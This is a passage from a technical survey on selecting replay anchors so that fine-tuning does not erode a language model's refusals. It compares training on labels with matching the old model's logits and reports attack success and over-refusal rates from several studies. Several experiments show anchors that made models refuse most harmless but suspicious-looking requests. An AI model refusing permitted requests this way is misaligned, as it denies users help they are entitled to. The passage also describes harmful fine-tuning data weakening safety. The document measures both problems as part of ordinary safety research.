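Hacohen and Tuytelaars trained ten networks for each of many combinations of $q$ and $s$. Removing some of the fastest-learned and some of the slowest-learned examples worked best, and a wide range of settings beat random selection. Favouring fast-learned examples worked better with a small memory, and favouring slow-learned examples worked better with a large one. Some of the figure captions reverse this, but the text and the comparison of rules support this version, since herding, which favours typical examples, helped only when the memory was small.

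The gains over random selection in that comparison were between 1.0 and 2.5 points. By comparison, making the random memory ten times larger raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 by ten points. Goldilocks also improved every existing replay algorithm that Hacohen and Tuytelaars tested it with. *Predicting the Susceptibility of Examples to Catastrophic Forgetting* (Hacohen and Tuytelaars, 2025), a later version of the work, calls the method Speed-Based Sampling and again reports improvements across many continual-learning benchmarks.

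The best mixture stayed about the same whether the second task involved one set of new classes or another, predicting how far an image had been rotated, or learning random labels. A developer can therefore choose $q$ and $s$ before seeing the new data, by using rotated copies of the old images as a stand-in for the next task. Although the experiments show that the right level of difficulty is fairly stable, the best anchors still depend on the new training, because fine-tuning may damage refusals about chemistry and leave those about locks intact.

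### Why the middle is worth most

A small calculation shows why medium examples could be the best ones to store. Suppose a model is right about an example as long as its score is positive. Further training lowers every old example's score by 3, and storing an example reduces the fall by 1 for others like it.

| Original score | After training without the anchor | After training with the anchor |
|---|---|---|
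| 6 | 3 | 4 |
| 2.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | −2.5 | −1.5 |

The anchor changes the result only for the middle group. In general, if training lowers scores by $D$ and an anchor gives back $h$, it rescues examples whose original score $m$ satisfies

$$D - h < m < D$$

This also explains why the best mixture changes with the size of the memory. A small memory does little to limit changes in the model, so scores may fall by 5. If one more anchor reduces the fall to 4, it preserves the examples that scored between 4 and 5, which are fairly easy. If many other anchors have already limited the fall to 2, one more preserves those between 1 and 2. The middle therefore moves towards the boundary as the protection improves.

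Which examples make the best anchors also depends on the amount of damage. If fine-tuning lowers scores by only 1, the examples worth rescuing are the borderline ones, with scores between 0 and 1. In the image experiments, the networks forgot much of the first task, so the damage was far greater. The finding that medium examples make the best anchors is therefore compatible with the earlier argument for borderline anchors after mild drift.

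The calculation assumes that every anchor helps its neighbours equally, which is unlikely. A clear-cut anchor whose score has fallen from 6 to 3 has an error of only 0.05, so replaying it barely changes the network. An anchor whose score has fallen from 0.5 to −2.5 has an error of 0.92 and a much larger effect, but a deep network may memorise that one example. Examples that the network learned slowly are often odd or mislabelled, so few other examples may benefit from replaying them.

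Theory also gives some support for storing examples between the clear-cut and the borderline. *Understanding the Forgetting of (Replay-based) Continual Learning via Feature Learning* (Wan, Ren and colleagues, 2025) analyses a small neural network that learns tasks in sequence. Forgetting depends on the angle between the tasks' main features, and replay widens the range of angles at which forgetting does little harm. The analysis supports storing examples at a moderate angle to the class prototype, which reduced forgetting on both artificial and real data. However, an example's angle to the prototype measures how unusual it is, so the result applies to moderately unusual examples rather than moderately uncertain ones.

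### Coverage and quotas

Goldilocks draws at random from the middle, so it may still store near-duplicates. Coverage methods deal with this by choosing examples that together lie close to as much of the old data as possible. In the simplest version, a stored example covers all the examples within a distance $\delta$ of it, and the method looks for the memory $L$ of size $b$ that covers the most:

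$$L^* = \arg\max_{|L| = b} \left| \bigcup_{x \in L} B_\delta(x) \right|$$

Here $B_\delta(x)$ is the set of examples within distance $\delta$ of $x$. The method repeatedly adds the example that covers the most examples not yet covered.

The first example chosen this way is the one with the most neighbours, so it is typical. Later choices come from less crowded regions because the dense ones are already covered. The selection therefore becomes more varied as the budget grows, without anyone having to set the proportion of typical to less typical examples.

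Yanowsky and Weinshall (2026), in *Leveraging Complementary Embeddings for Replay Selection in Continual Learning with Small Buffers*, tested a smoother version of this rule on CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks. They also proposed measuring coverage in two embeddings at once, the classifier's own and one learned without labels. A classifier tends to ignore differences that don't matter for its current classes, but these may matter once new classes arrive. The table shows average percent accuracy over the whole sequence of tasks for one of the training methods they tried.

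| Images in memory | Random | Coverage | Coverage in two embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 41.7 | 49.3 | 51.0 |
| 500 | 54.1 | 60.3 | 61.6 |
| 2,000 | 65.1 | 68.1 | 69.2 |

These gains are considerably larger than those of Goldilocks, although the tests differ too much for a direct comparison. They are largest when the memory holds the fewest images per class. By the end of the sequence, a memory of 100 images holds one per class, and a typical image is a much better choice than a random one. Every rule in the experiment stored the same number of images per class, so the whole gain comes from choosing better images within each class.

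When some classes are much more common than others, the number of examples stored from each class matters more than which examples are chosen. Shanbhag and colleagues tested the two effects separately on an imbalanced version of CIFAR-100, with 100 stored images. Selecting images at random gave 44.7% accuracy. Selecting for coverage without regard to class gave 46.3%, while selecting at random with equal quotas for each class gave 52.9%. Selecting for coverage within the quotas gave 55.1%. On the balanced version, the four methods scored within about one point of each other.

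Kalb and colleagues found much the same when they added new classes to their street-scene model. Lorries, buses and motorcycles appeared only in the second of three tasks, and random selection often stored too few of them. The best method balanced the classes and discarded images that looked alike. It raised the score for lorries from 14.3 to 37.6 and for buses from 24.2 to 53.1. Choosing images by loss or entropy didn't solve the problem. These results support setting a quota for each topic when choosing harmful requests.

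CARES, the full method of Shanbhag and colleagues, also gives less weight to examples with very distant neighbours or in very crowded regions. When some labels were wrong, it reached 62.1% on CIFAR-100, compared with 58.8% for random selection. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, it reached 49.4%, compared with 37.1%. But CARES measures similarity with a network pretrained on ImageNet, from which Tiny-ImageNet was taken, so the Tiny-ImageNet gap may be larger than it would be on unfamiliar data.

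Influence functions could be used to choose examples more directly, by storing those that most affect what the model retains. Two methods in the comparison by Shanbhag and colleagues have related aims. GCR selects examples whose gradients add up to roughly the gradient of all the old data. BCSR treats the choice of memory as an optimisation problem with the network's training nested inside it. On balanced CIFAR-100, GCR was no better than random selection (58.7% against 59.0%), while BCSR reached 61.6%, about the same as CARES. On Tiny-ImageNet, BCSR took 6.8 times as long as CARES and was five points less accurate. In a separate test on CIFAR-10 with 200 stored images, GCR reached 42.3%, against 32.6% for plain random replay. Selecting examples by their gradients can therefore help, but selecting them for simple coverage often works as well and takes less computation.

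Some recent systems combine different kinds of example. According to Yanowsky and Weinshall, Rainbow Memory balances criteria such as diversity and uncertainty. *H2C* (2025), a method for predicting how road users will move, keeps one memory of examples with diverse gradients and another of examples chosen at random. *ProDER*, which stores both central and outlying examples, lost at most 0.045 in accuracy when identifying types of electrical fault, compared with up to 0.123 for an established replay method. ProDER also changes the training loss in several ways, so the improvement can't be credited to the mixture of examples alone.

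### Predicting what a language model will forget

Developers sometimes correct a language model's mistakes with a few extra training steps, but the model may then get many old examples wrong. Developers usually counter this by replaying old examples at random. If they could predict which examples the model will forget, they could choose anchors more precisely.

The gradient formula for an anchor's effect on another input applies equally to the effect of new data on old examples. This suggests a way to predict whether the model will still refuse an old request, by adding the estimated change to the request's original score. The margin alone isn't enough, since fine-tuning can reverse a clear-cut refusal in Faroese without affecting the same refusal in English.

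Replaying the examples predicted to suffer most can also work worse than replaying random ones. MIR picks the stored examples whose loss it expects to rise the most after the next training step. In the CIFAR-10 test reported by Shanbhag and colleagues, it reached 21.5% accuracy with 200 stored images, eleven points below random replay, and was still three points below with 2,000 images. MIR chooses which stored examples to replay rather than which examples to store, but the result fits the idea that the model can't retain some of the worst-affected examples even with replay.

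A developer who already has the new data can look for the middle group by experiment. They fine-tune once without anchors and once with a random set of anchors, then compare the two models on old examples outside that set. Replay can preserve correct answers on the examples that only the second model gets right, and similar examples are good candidates for the final anchors. Some responses will differ because of sampling noise, so it is worth repeating both runs. This takes several rounds of fine-tuning, but it measures the effect of replay instead of inferring it from a difficulty score.

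The difficulty of the new examples also affects forgetting. Sanyal et al. (2025), in *Upweighting Easy Samples in Fine-Tuning Mitigates Forgetting*, gave more weight to the easy examples in the new dataset and used no anchors. They fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, on maths problems. Compared with standard fine-tuning, the model kept 5.4% more accuracy on its earlier abilities and was 0.8% less accurate on a maths test. Easy examples produce small errors and so change the model less, which means that giving them more weight leaves less forgetting for anchors to correct.

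## Training on labels compared with matching the old model's outputs

An anchor has an input and a target. "Clear-cut" and "borderline" describe the input, but the target affects which inputs are worth storing. For instance, Brignac and colleagues found that herding beat random selection when a network trained on labels alone, but did far worse when the network also trained on stored outputs.

### Three targets and their losses

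Take the model that either refuses or answers. Its score is $f$ and its probability of refusing is $p = \sigma(f)$. Before fine-tuning, these were $f_{\text{old}}$ and $p_{\text{old}}$. A developer can train the model on a hard label $y$, on the old probability, or on the old logit, which here is simply the score. The hard label uses the logistic loss from the worked example, $L_{\text{label}}$. The losses for the two stored outputs are

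$$L_{\text{prob}} = p_{\text{old}} \log \frac{p_{\text{old}}}{p} + (1-p_{\text{old}}) \log \frac{1-p_{\text{old}}}{1-p}$$

$$L_{\text{logit}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(f - f_{\text{old}})^2$$

$L_{\text{prob}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The gradient with respect to the score $f$ is $p - y$ for a hard label, $p - p_{\text{old}}$ for $L_{\text{prob}}$, and $f - f_{\text{old}}$ for the score-matching loss. An anchor's gradient is therefore always proportional to the gap between the model's current output and the target, measured in probability for the first two losses and in score for the third.

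In the worked example, the model refuses with probability $\sigma(2x)$ until fine-tuning lowers $b$. The table shows how strongly each stored output pulls $b$ back up.

| $b$ after fine-tuning | Probability at 3 | Probability at 0.25 | Logit at 3 | Logit at 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 0.004 | 0.245 | 1 | 1 |
| −4 | 0.117 | 0.593 | 4 | 4 |
| −7 | 0.729 | 0.621 | 7 | 7 |

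Before the model drifts, neither kind of stored output exerts any pull, because the model already matches it, but a hard label at 0.25 already pulls with a strength of 0.378. Khan and Swaroop show why this initial pull is a problem only for small anchor sets. At the end of the original training, the label pulls from all the old examples and the pull from any penalty on large parameters cancel each other out, but the label pulls from a handful of anchors do not.

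When $b$ has fallen to −1, the stored probability pulls 58 times as hard at 0.25 as at 3. The stored logit pulls equally hard at both, since every score has fallen by exactly 1. The advantage of borderline anchors therefore depends on the loss. The reason is the curvature weight again. For small changes,

$$p - p_{\text{old}} \approx p_{\text{old}}(1-p_{\text{old}})\,(f - f_{\text{old}})$$

so matching probabilities discounts a change in score wherever the old model was confident. Khan and Swaroop derive their rule of storing high-curvature examples from this approximation. Squared error on logits applies no such discount, so it gives no reason to follow the rule.

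If the slope stays at 2 and the new data pull $b$ down with constant strength, the boundary settles in these places:

| Anchor | New data pull with 0.05 | New data pull with 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Stored probability at 3 | 1.55 | 2.58 |
| Stored probability at 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.62 |
| Stored logit at 3 or at 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.15 |

A single borderline anchor with a hard label overshot to −1.22 and −0.17 unless it was paired with a harmless anchor. With a stored output, it stays on the right side without the second anchor. The clear-cut anchor reacts as slowly with a stored probability as it did with a label, because the old probability at 3 is 0.998, almost the same as the label of 1. The exact figures for logits depend on the weight the developer gives that loss, but the two positions remain equal at any weight.

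If fine-tuning changes the slope instead, clear-cut anchors have more effect under logit matching. Suppose $w$ falls from 2 to 1. The score drops by 3 at $x = 3$ but by only 0.25 at $x = 0.25$. The pull on the slope is the gap times $x$, so the clear-cut anchor pulls 144 times as hard. But logit matching penalises a fall from 6 to 5 as much as a fall from 0.5 to −0.5, though only the second changes what the model usually does. It may therefore hinder changes that the new task needs and that no user would notice.

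### Temperature turns one loss into the other

Matching a model's outputs is an old technique for copying a large network, the teacher, into a small one, the student. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) called it distillation in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. They point out that the probabilities a network gives to wrong answers carry information. For example, a network might give a picture of a BMW a tiny probability of being a garbage truck and a far smaller one of being a carrot. Training on hard labels discards this information. Matching probabilities keeps it in principle, but probabilities as small as $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-9}$ hardly affect the loss.

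Their solution is to divide the logits $z_i$ by a temperature $T$ before turning them into probabilities:

$$q_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A higher temperature spreads the probability more evenly. Teacher and student use the same $T$ during training, and the student goes back to $T = 1$ afterwards. If the teacher's logits are $v_i$ and its softened probabilities $p_i$, the gradient for each of the $N$ classes is

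$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i} = \frac{1}{T}(q_i - p_i) \approx \frac{1}{N T^2}(z_i - v_i)$$

The approximation holds when $T$ is large compared with the logits and each set of logits averages to zero. Matching logits is thus the high-temperature limit of matching probabilities. *Comparing Kullback-Leibler Divergence and Mean Squared Error Loss in Knowledge Distillation* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2021) also covers the opposite limit, where $T$ approaches zero and the loss concentrates on matching labels. In its experiments, squared error on logits worked better than the KL divergence, but the KL divergence with a small $T$ helped when some labels were wrong.

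Temperature therefore controls how much an anchor's margin affects its pull. In the worked example with $b = -1$, the borderline anchor pulls 58 times as hard as the clear-cut one at $T = 1$, 4.4 times at $T = 2$, 1.5 times at $T = 4$ and 1.1 times at $T = 10$.

Matching every logit has a drawback when there are many classes. Hinton and colleagues note that the teacher's training barely constrains its very negative logits, so these may be mostly noise. When their student had only 30 units in each hidden layer, temperatures between 2.5 and 4 worked better than higher ones, which suggests that ignoring those logits can help. The problem is larger for a language model, because it scores every token in its vocabulary at each position, and nearly all of them would be absurd there. Squared error also penalises adding the same number to every logit, although this doesn't change the probabilities.

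Guo, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety*, avoid most of this by matching only the $K$ tokens that the old model considers likeliest and treating the rest as one:

$$\ell = \sum_{v \in \text{top } K} q(v) \log \frac{q(v)}{p(v)} + \bar{q} \log \frac{\bar{q}}{\bar{p}}$$

Here $q$ and $p$ are the old and current models' probabilities for the next token, and $\bar{q}$ and $\bar{p}$ are the total probabilities they give to all tokens outside the top $K$. The loss averages this expression over the positions in the response. The developer has to store only $K$ numbers per position.

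### How much stored outputs add

Hinton and colleagues distilled a network for handwritten digits without showing the student any 3s. The student misclassified 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test set, mostly because its bias for that class was too low. Once they raised the bias, it got 98.6% of the threes right. It had evidently learned what a 3 looks like from the teacher's outputs on other digits. If the same holds for chat models, stored outputs on some topics might protect behaviour on topics that the anchors leave out, which bare labels can't do as directly.

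Dark experience replay applies the idea to continual learning. Buzzega, Boschini and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning*, store a random sample of old inputs with the logits the network gave them. They then add the squared difference between the network's current logits and the stored ones to the loss on new data. A second version also trains on the stored examples' labels. The table shows the percent accuracy of both versions and of plain replay on labels after the last task. On CIFAR-10, the network had to choose among all ten classes. The digit test had 20 tasks with the same classes, each with the pixels scrambled differently.

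| Images stored | CIFAR-10, labels | CIFAR-10, logits | CIFAR-10, both | Digits, labels | Digits, logits | Digits, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 44.8 | 61.9 | 64.9 | 72.4 | 81.7 | 83.6 |
| 500 | 57.7 | 70.5 | 72.7 | 80.6 | 87.3 | 88.2 |
| 5,120 | 82.5 | 83.8 | 85.2 | 89.9 | 91.7 | 92.3 |

Logits helped most when the memory was small, as it usually is with anchors. But when the researchers gave the network the task each CIFAR-10 image came from, labels and logits did about equally well with 200 images in memory, and labels did slightly better with 5,120 (97.0% against 95.4%).

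Buzzega and colleagues put the labels back because their method stores logits while the network is still learning, so some of the logits come from a network strongly biased by earlier tasks. A developer with a finished chat model doesn't have this problem, because they can compute all the logits from that model. The networks trained on stored logits were less overconfident than those trained on labels. This may be because, as in the worked example, training on hard labels keeps making the slope steeper, while training on stored outputs stops changing the slope once it returns to its old value.

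Khan and Swaroop compared the two methods on the same borderline, high-curvature examples, training one model on the true labels and the other on the old model's predictions. In one test, a classifier that separated odd digits from even ones had to adapt to the removal of every 8. Training on predictions needed 5% of the old data to keep accuracy near 90%, while training on labels needed 10%. Part of the gain may come from a penalty on parameter changes, which only the method with predictions used.

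The choice of target may also help explain why borderline examples worked better for Pan and colleagues, who matched the old model's probabilities, than for Hacohen and Tuytelaars, who trained on labels.

### Medium-difficulty examples in distillation

In *Medium-Difficulty Samples Constitute Smoothed Decision Boundary for Knowledge Distillation on Pruned Datasets*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue for keeping examples of medium difficulty when a small student model trains on a teacher's outputs. They accept the usual argument that hard examples describe the teacher's boundary best because they lie near it. But a small student can't reproduce the teacher's fine distinctions, so when it trains on hard examples, its boundary drifts into neighbouring classes. Easy examples sit so close together that the boundary they define leaves out much of each class. Medium-difficulty examples should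 give a smoother version of the teacher's boundary that the student can learn.

To test this, they ranked the CIFAR-100 training images by the teacher's loss on the correct label, then trained a much smaller student network on only the hardest, easiest or middle part of the ranking. The student's training loss weighted the teacher's outputs, at a temperature of 4, by 0.9 and the labels by 0.1. The table gives the student's accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs.

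| Images kept | 40% | 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 56.0 | 63.9 |
| Hard | 54.2 | 65.0 |
| Easy | 56.2 | 63.6 |
| Medium | 57.6 | 65.6 |

Images of medium difficulty did best at both sizes, while hard and easy images swapped places between the two sizes, as they do in ordinary training. On ImageNet, the full method reached 70.0% with half the images, compared with 69.4% for random images and 70.7% for distillation on the whole dataset. It also rescales the teacher's logits to make up for the missing images, so the choice of images doesn't account for all of its gain over random images.

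The experiment by Chen and colleagues supports medium examples for accuracy, but it is weaker evidence that they preserve the teacher's boundaries. Agreement between the student's boundaries and the teacher's was highest with easy, clear-cut images (0.054), slightly lower with medium ones (0.051) and lowest with hard ones (0.046). Chen and colleagues argue that medium images are still the best compromise because training on easy images was less stable.

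The capacity argument also applies less to anchors. A fine-tuned chat model is as large as the old one and starts with the old boundary, so it can represent that boundary. Also, 40% of CIFAR-100 is 20,000 images, far more than any likely set of anchors. The trouble with the hardest examples probably does carry over. Chen and colleagues show some that are cluttered or mislabelled, and those are poor anchors under any loss.

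### Labels and logits tested separately on refusals

*Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) applied dark experience replay to refusals, in a setting where a company lets customers fine-tune its model on their own data. The company stores harmful requests, refusals and the safe model's logits, and replays them during fine-tuning. Across three model families and three tasks (maths, sentiment and code), this led to lower attack success rates than five other continual-learning methods, including when the customer's data contained harmful examples. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training on logits instead of labels, because the other methods differ in much more than the training target.

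Ruellan and Benavides-Prado did isolate it. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, two open chat models, on three tasks in a row: completing code, summarising German news and answering science questions. Each task had 5,000 examples, to which they added the same 500 anchors. Of these, 350 were harmful requests with a refusal, and 150 were harmless requests that looked suspicious, with a helpful answer. They kept only requests that the original model already handled correctly. The loss was

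$$L = L_{\text{new}} + \beta\, L_{\text{label}} + \alpha\, L_{\text{logit}}$$

with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ each set to 0 or 1. For a language model, training on labels means treating every token of the supplied response as the one correct next token. The logit term compares the current and original models' scores over the whole vocabulary at each position in that same response. The two signals therefore used identical anchors and differed only in the target.

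They measured the attack success rate on 240 harmful requests. They measured over-refusal on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, with 250 from XSTest and 500 harder examples from OR-Bench. The table gives percentages after the third task, averaged over three task orders.

| Model and training | Attack success | Over-refusal, XSTest | Over-refusal, harder set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral before fine-tuning | 52.1 | 4.8 | 13.0 |
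| No anchors | 69.6 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| Labels | 1.0 | 28.0 | 66.4 |
| Logits | 46.7 | 7.9 | 18.1 |
| Both | 7.1 | 17.3 | 60.5 |
| Llama before fine-tuning | 5.8 | 4.8 | 72.4 |
| No anchors | 38.3 | 3.5 | 11.1 |
| Labels | 1.2 | 24.9 | 77.2 |
| Logits | 4.9 | 4.5 | 74.9 |
| Both | 1.4 | 10.5 | 72.3 |

Mistral originally fulfilled half of the harmful requests. Training on labels made it refuse nearly all of them, along with two thirds of the harder harmless requests, while matching the old model's logits kept both refusal rates close to where they started. Llama had little harmful behaviour to remove, so the two methods differed mainly on XSTest, where training on labels raised over-refusal fivefold and matching logits left it unchanged.

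The overshoot resembles the one in the worked example, where a borderline refusal with a hard label keeps pushing the boundary towards harmless requests after the drift has been repaired. More than two thirds of the anchors were refusals, and the models trained on each anchor nine times over the three tasks. But the original models had already refused these requests, so some of the effect may come from learning to imitate the supplied refusals rather than from correcting errors.

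If this imbalance is part of the cause, more harmless anchors should help. On Mistral, with both signals on, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tried 250 harmful and 250 harmless anchors in two of the task orders. Over-refusal on the harder set fell from 58.8% to 48.0% in the first order and from 64.6% to 50.0% in the second, while attack success rose from 8.3% to 13.8% and from 6.7% to 7.9%. Over-refusal was still far above the original 13.0%, so balancing the number of anchors isn't enough to restore the old boundary.

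Adding logits to labels reduced the over-refusal, but on Mistral it also made the reduction in attack success smaller. Scores on the three new tasks hardly differed between training targets, so a developer who tests only those tasks would not notice either effect. How close a model's internal representation of refusal stayed to the original did not predict safety.

The difference in over-refusal between training on labels and matching logits is large enough to trust. It recurred with three random seeds in one task order and, less strongly, in a single run on Gemma-2-9B, where labels raised over-refusal on the harder set from 79.0% to 91.6% and logits raised it to 82.4%. Automated judges scored every response, and no human checked the scores. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tried only one number of anchors and one weight each for labels and logits, and a smaller weight on the labels might well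 have caused less over-refusal. They didn't choose anchors by margin, so the study doesn't show whether clear-cut or borderline anchors work better with either method.

### Stored outputs preserve faults too

Mistral's 46.7% attack success rate counts as a success only if the aim is to keep the old model's responses rather than to preserve intended behaviour. The two aims also conflict for Llama, which initially refused 72.4% of the harder harmless requests. Fine-tuning without anchors cut this to 11.1% but made the model much less safe. Matching logits restored both the safety and the over-refusal.

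The original model's quality also limits how well this method can repair a damaged model. Guo and colleagues trained three chat models on a database task with 1,500 harmful examples mixed in, which raised their attack success rates to just over 60%. They then trained each damaged model to match the original's probabilities on harmful requests and its own pre-repair probabilities on the database task. When training and repair used the same minimal prompt format, the rates fell to 20.1%, 26.0% and 9.4%, compared with 18.6%, 29.6% and 6.7% for the original models in that format. A better original model would presumably have given a better repair.

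Ruellan and Benavides-Prado had already discarded the anchors that the old model gets wrong, so doing that doesn't solve this problem. Even when the old model handles a request correctly, its stored output includes the probability of the wrong response. In the worked example, the old model refuses to help pick the neighbour's lock 62% of the time, so an anchor that preserves this output exactly also preserves the 38% chance of helping. Matching outputs also keeps the model as a whole near its old state, including on requests that resemble none of the anchors.

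Training on responses that the old model writes falls between training on labels and matching the old model's outputs. *GR-SAP* (2026) describes a method in which the model generates safety examples that are added to the fine-tuning data. It reports far fewer harmful responses than with ordinary fine-tuning, and argues that external safety datasets can transfer poorly between models or even do damage. If a developer samples many responses to each request and trains on all of them, the average target equals the old probabilities, so training initially exerts little pull on the model. Discarding the bad responses first moves the target towards a hard label and lets the developer decide, for each request, how far to correct the model.

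Developers can also choose among the other targets separately for each anchor. The old model is nearly always right on clear-cut requests, so its stored logits contain few errors there, and they influence training as strongly as they do on other requests. Its outputs are least reliable on borderline requests, so checked labels can correct the most there, provided that harmless anchors balance the harmful ones. No experiment here has tested using logits for clear-cut requests and labels for borderline ones, and Mistral's result suggests that even logits from requests a model handles well can preserve its faults elsewhere. If the right response to a request is disputed, storing the old output means treating whatever the old model happened to do as correct.

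## Which harmful requests best preserve refusal

An anchor for preserving refusal is usually a harmful request with a refusal as its target. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (Pham, Thalanki and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of choosing these requests, with budgets from 50 to 1,000 requests.

They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta, on 20,000 Alpaca examples and added anchors from a pool of 2,483 safety examples. One rule chose the anchors at random, another took equal numbers at random from each category of harm, and a third took the examples closest to each category's centre. The fine-tuned models then answered 700 harmful requests, and another model scored each answer from 0 (no harm) to 4 (severe harm). Without anchors, the average score was 2.37.

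| Anchors | 50 | 100 | 150 | 250 | 350 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.16 | 1.84 | 1.48 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Even spread | 2.13 | 1.82 | 1.32 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Central | 2.06 | 1.52 | 1.23 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Even spread, refusals only | 2.07 | 1.59 | 1.19 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Central, refusals only | 2.09 | 1.48 | 1.20 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.61 |

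With 100 anchors, central examples gave a score of 1.52, well below the 1.82 from an even spread and the 1.84 from random choice. This advantage had disappeared by 250 anchors, and with 1,000 the central examples did slightly worse than the others. Attack success rates on a second benchmark showed the same reversal. The theory of small and large budgets predicts this switch from typical to more varied examples.

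This result is tentative because only some of the examples in the pool are refusals of harmful requests, while others are safe answers to questionable requests or responses to harmless ones. When Pham and colleagues tried 50 examples of each type, refusals of harmful requests reduced harm the most. The centres depend on the responses as well as the requests, so the central rule may have worked partly by picking more plain refusals. The last two rows of the table support this. When both rules were limited to refusals, the gap at 100 anchors shrank from 0.30 to 0.11, which is within the margin of error for the even spread, and at 50 and 150 the gap practically disappeared.

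The central rule also had only one run at each budget. Its set of 350 refusals should contain its set of 250, yet the attack success rate was higher with the larger set (15.2% against 13.1%), so a difference of a couple of points between single runs means little. At the largest budget, each unrestricted rule takes 40% of the pool, so the sets overlap substantially and the differences between rules must shrink.

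The model appears to be the base version of Llama 2, which has had no safety training, rather than the chat version. If so, the anchors were teaching refusal instead of preserving it, which is the kind of learning the small-budget theory describes. Pham and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with 50 and 100 anchors on other models, including two that already had chat training. Evenly spread refusals always beat random examples, but the researchers didn't test the central rule on these models.

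### Requests the model fails to refuse

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataRx*, did test it, along with a method that takes the model's own behaviour into account. They gave three chat models harmful requests and separated the ones each model refused from the ones it answered unsafely. They then paired every request with the same one-sentence refusal and fine-tuned each model on one group or the other. For all three models, training on the requests answered unsafely gave lower attack success rates than training on the refused ones. The description of this test doesn't give the sizes of the two groups, so the training budgets may not have been equal.

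The full method replaces the two groups with a continuous score. It starts from 100 refusals and 100 harmful answers and averages the model's internal activity over each set. For any request and response, $R$ measures how much closer the activity is to the average refusal than to the average harmful answer. The score of a candidate anchor is

$$\text{gap}(x) = R(x, y_{\text{ref}}) - R(x, y_{\text{own}})$$

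where $y_{\text{ref}}$ is the response supplied with the anchor and $y_{\text{own}}$ is what the model says before fine-tuning. In one example, the model responded to a question about defacing Mount Rushmore with a warning that began by praising the question. The supplied refusal was much firmer, so the gap was large (0.24). A question about robbing the Louvre had a gap of −0.02 because the model already refused it.

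The researchers fine-tuned three chat models on seven tasks, including maths, translation and code, with one anchor for every 100 task examples, or roughly 70 to 100 anchors. They took the anchors from two public safety datasets, Aegis and BeaverTails. The table gives the attack success rate in percent, averaged over the tasks. The even and central rules are the refusals-only versions.

| Anchors | Llama 3, Aegis | Qwen2.5, Aegis | Mistral, Aegis | Llama 3, BeaverTails | Qwen2.5, BeaverTails | Mistral, BeaverTails |
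|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2 | 19.1 | 78.8 | 20.2 | 19.1 | 78.8 |
| Random | 7.5 | 13.8 | 37.8 | 59.2 | 50.1 | 88.3 |
| Even spread | 6.0 | 5.7 | 32.9 | 27.9 | 22.7 | 71.7 |
| Central | 6.8 | 7.7 | 32.7 | 31.1 | 27.7 | 69.4 |
| Largest gap | 4.3 | 4.6 | 30.0 | 13.7 | 12.3 | 62.4 |

Central requests did worse than an even spread on Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, at about the budget where they had looked best on Llama 2. They did slightly better than an even spread on Mistral, which had by far the weakest refusals before fine-tuning. Mistral initially fulfilled 65.5% of harmful requests on one benchmark, compared with 12.8% for Llama 3 and 9.5% for Qwen2.5. This fits the idea that typical examples help a model that still has a lot to learn about refusing, though the differences on Mistral are small.

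Anchors with the largest gap had the lowest average in every column. Part of their advantage is that the score filters out bad labels. All three models were less safe with random BeaverTails examples as anchors than with no anchors, evidently because many of the supplied responses were poor. In one of the lowest-ranked examples, the response went along with a request about slipping an insect into someone's food.

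A further test separated the two effects by ranking examples either by how strongly the supplied response refuses or by the gap, with 100 anchors in each case. Ranking by the gap gave a lower average attack success rate for every combination of model and dataset. For Llama 3, the rate fell from 3.4% to 0.7% on Aegis and from 6.7% to 3.2% on BeaverTails. So knowing where the model fails helps, beyond knowing which labels are sound. However, models with better safety scores also tended to refuse more harmless requests.

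### Repair counted as preservation

Training on an anchor that pairs a refusal with a request the original model didn't refuse corrects the model's behaviour rather than preserving it, and attack success rate doesn't separate the two effects. Suppose a model refuses 90 of 100 harmful requests. After fine-tuning with one anchor set, it still refuses 88 of those 90 but none of the other ten, so its attack success rate is 12%. With a second set, it refuses 82 of the 90 and all ten of the others, for a rate of 8%. The second set gives the lower attack success rate but loses eight of the original refusals, compared with two for the first.

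The second set is the right choice for a developer who only wants a safe model. But retention, here the share of old refusals that the model still makes, is the useful measure of which anchors preserve behaviour.

Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, were openly doing repair. They studied reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. Using a probe trained to predict refusals from internal activity, they found that several poorly aligned models seemed set to refuse harmful requests for most of their reasoning. The predicted chance of refusal then dropped sharply in the last few tokens before the answer. The researchers call this drop the refusal cliff. Their selection rule takes the requests with the largest drop,

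$$\text{drop}(x) = I(x) - I'(x)$$

where $I$ is the probe's score on the plateau during the reasoning and $I'$ is its score at the end.

They chose 700 of 40,000 safety examples this way and fine-tuned two models. The table gives attack success rates in percent on two benchmarks.

| Training examples | Llama-based model, first benchmark | Qwen-based model, first benchmark | Llama-based model, second benchmark | Qwen-based model, second benchmark |
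|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0 | 31.2 | 19.0 | 38.0 |
| All 40,000 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 5,600 chosen by a safety classifier | 4.0 | 1.5 | 6.5 | 1.8 |
| 700 with the largest drop | 5.0 | 3.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

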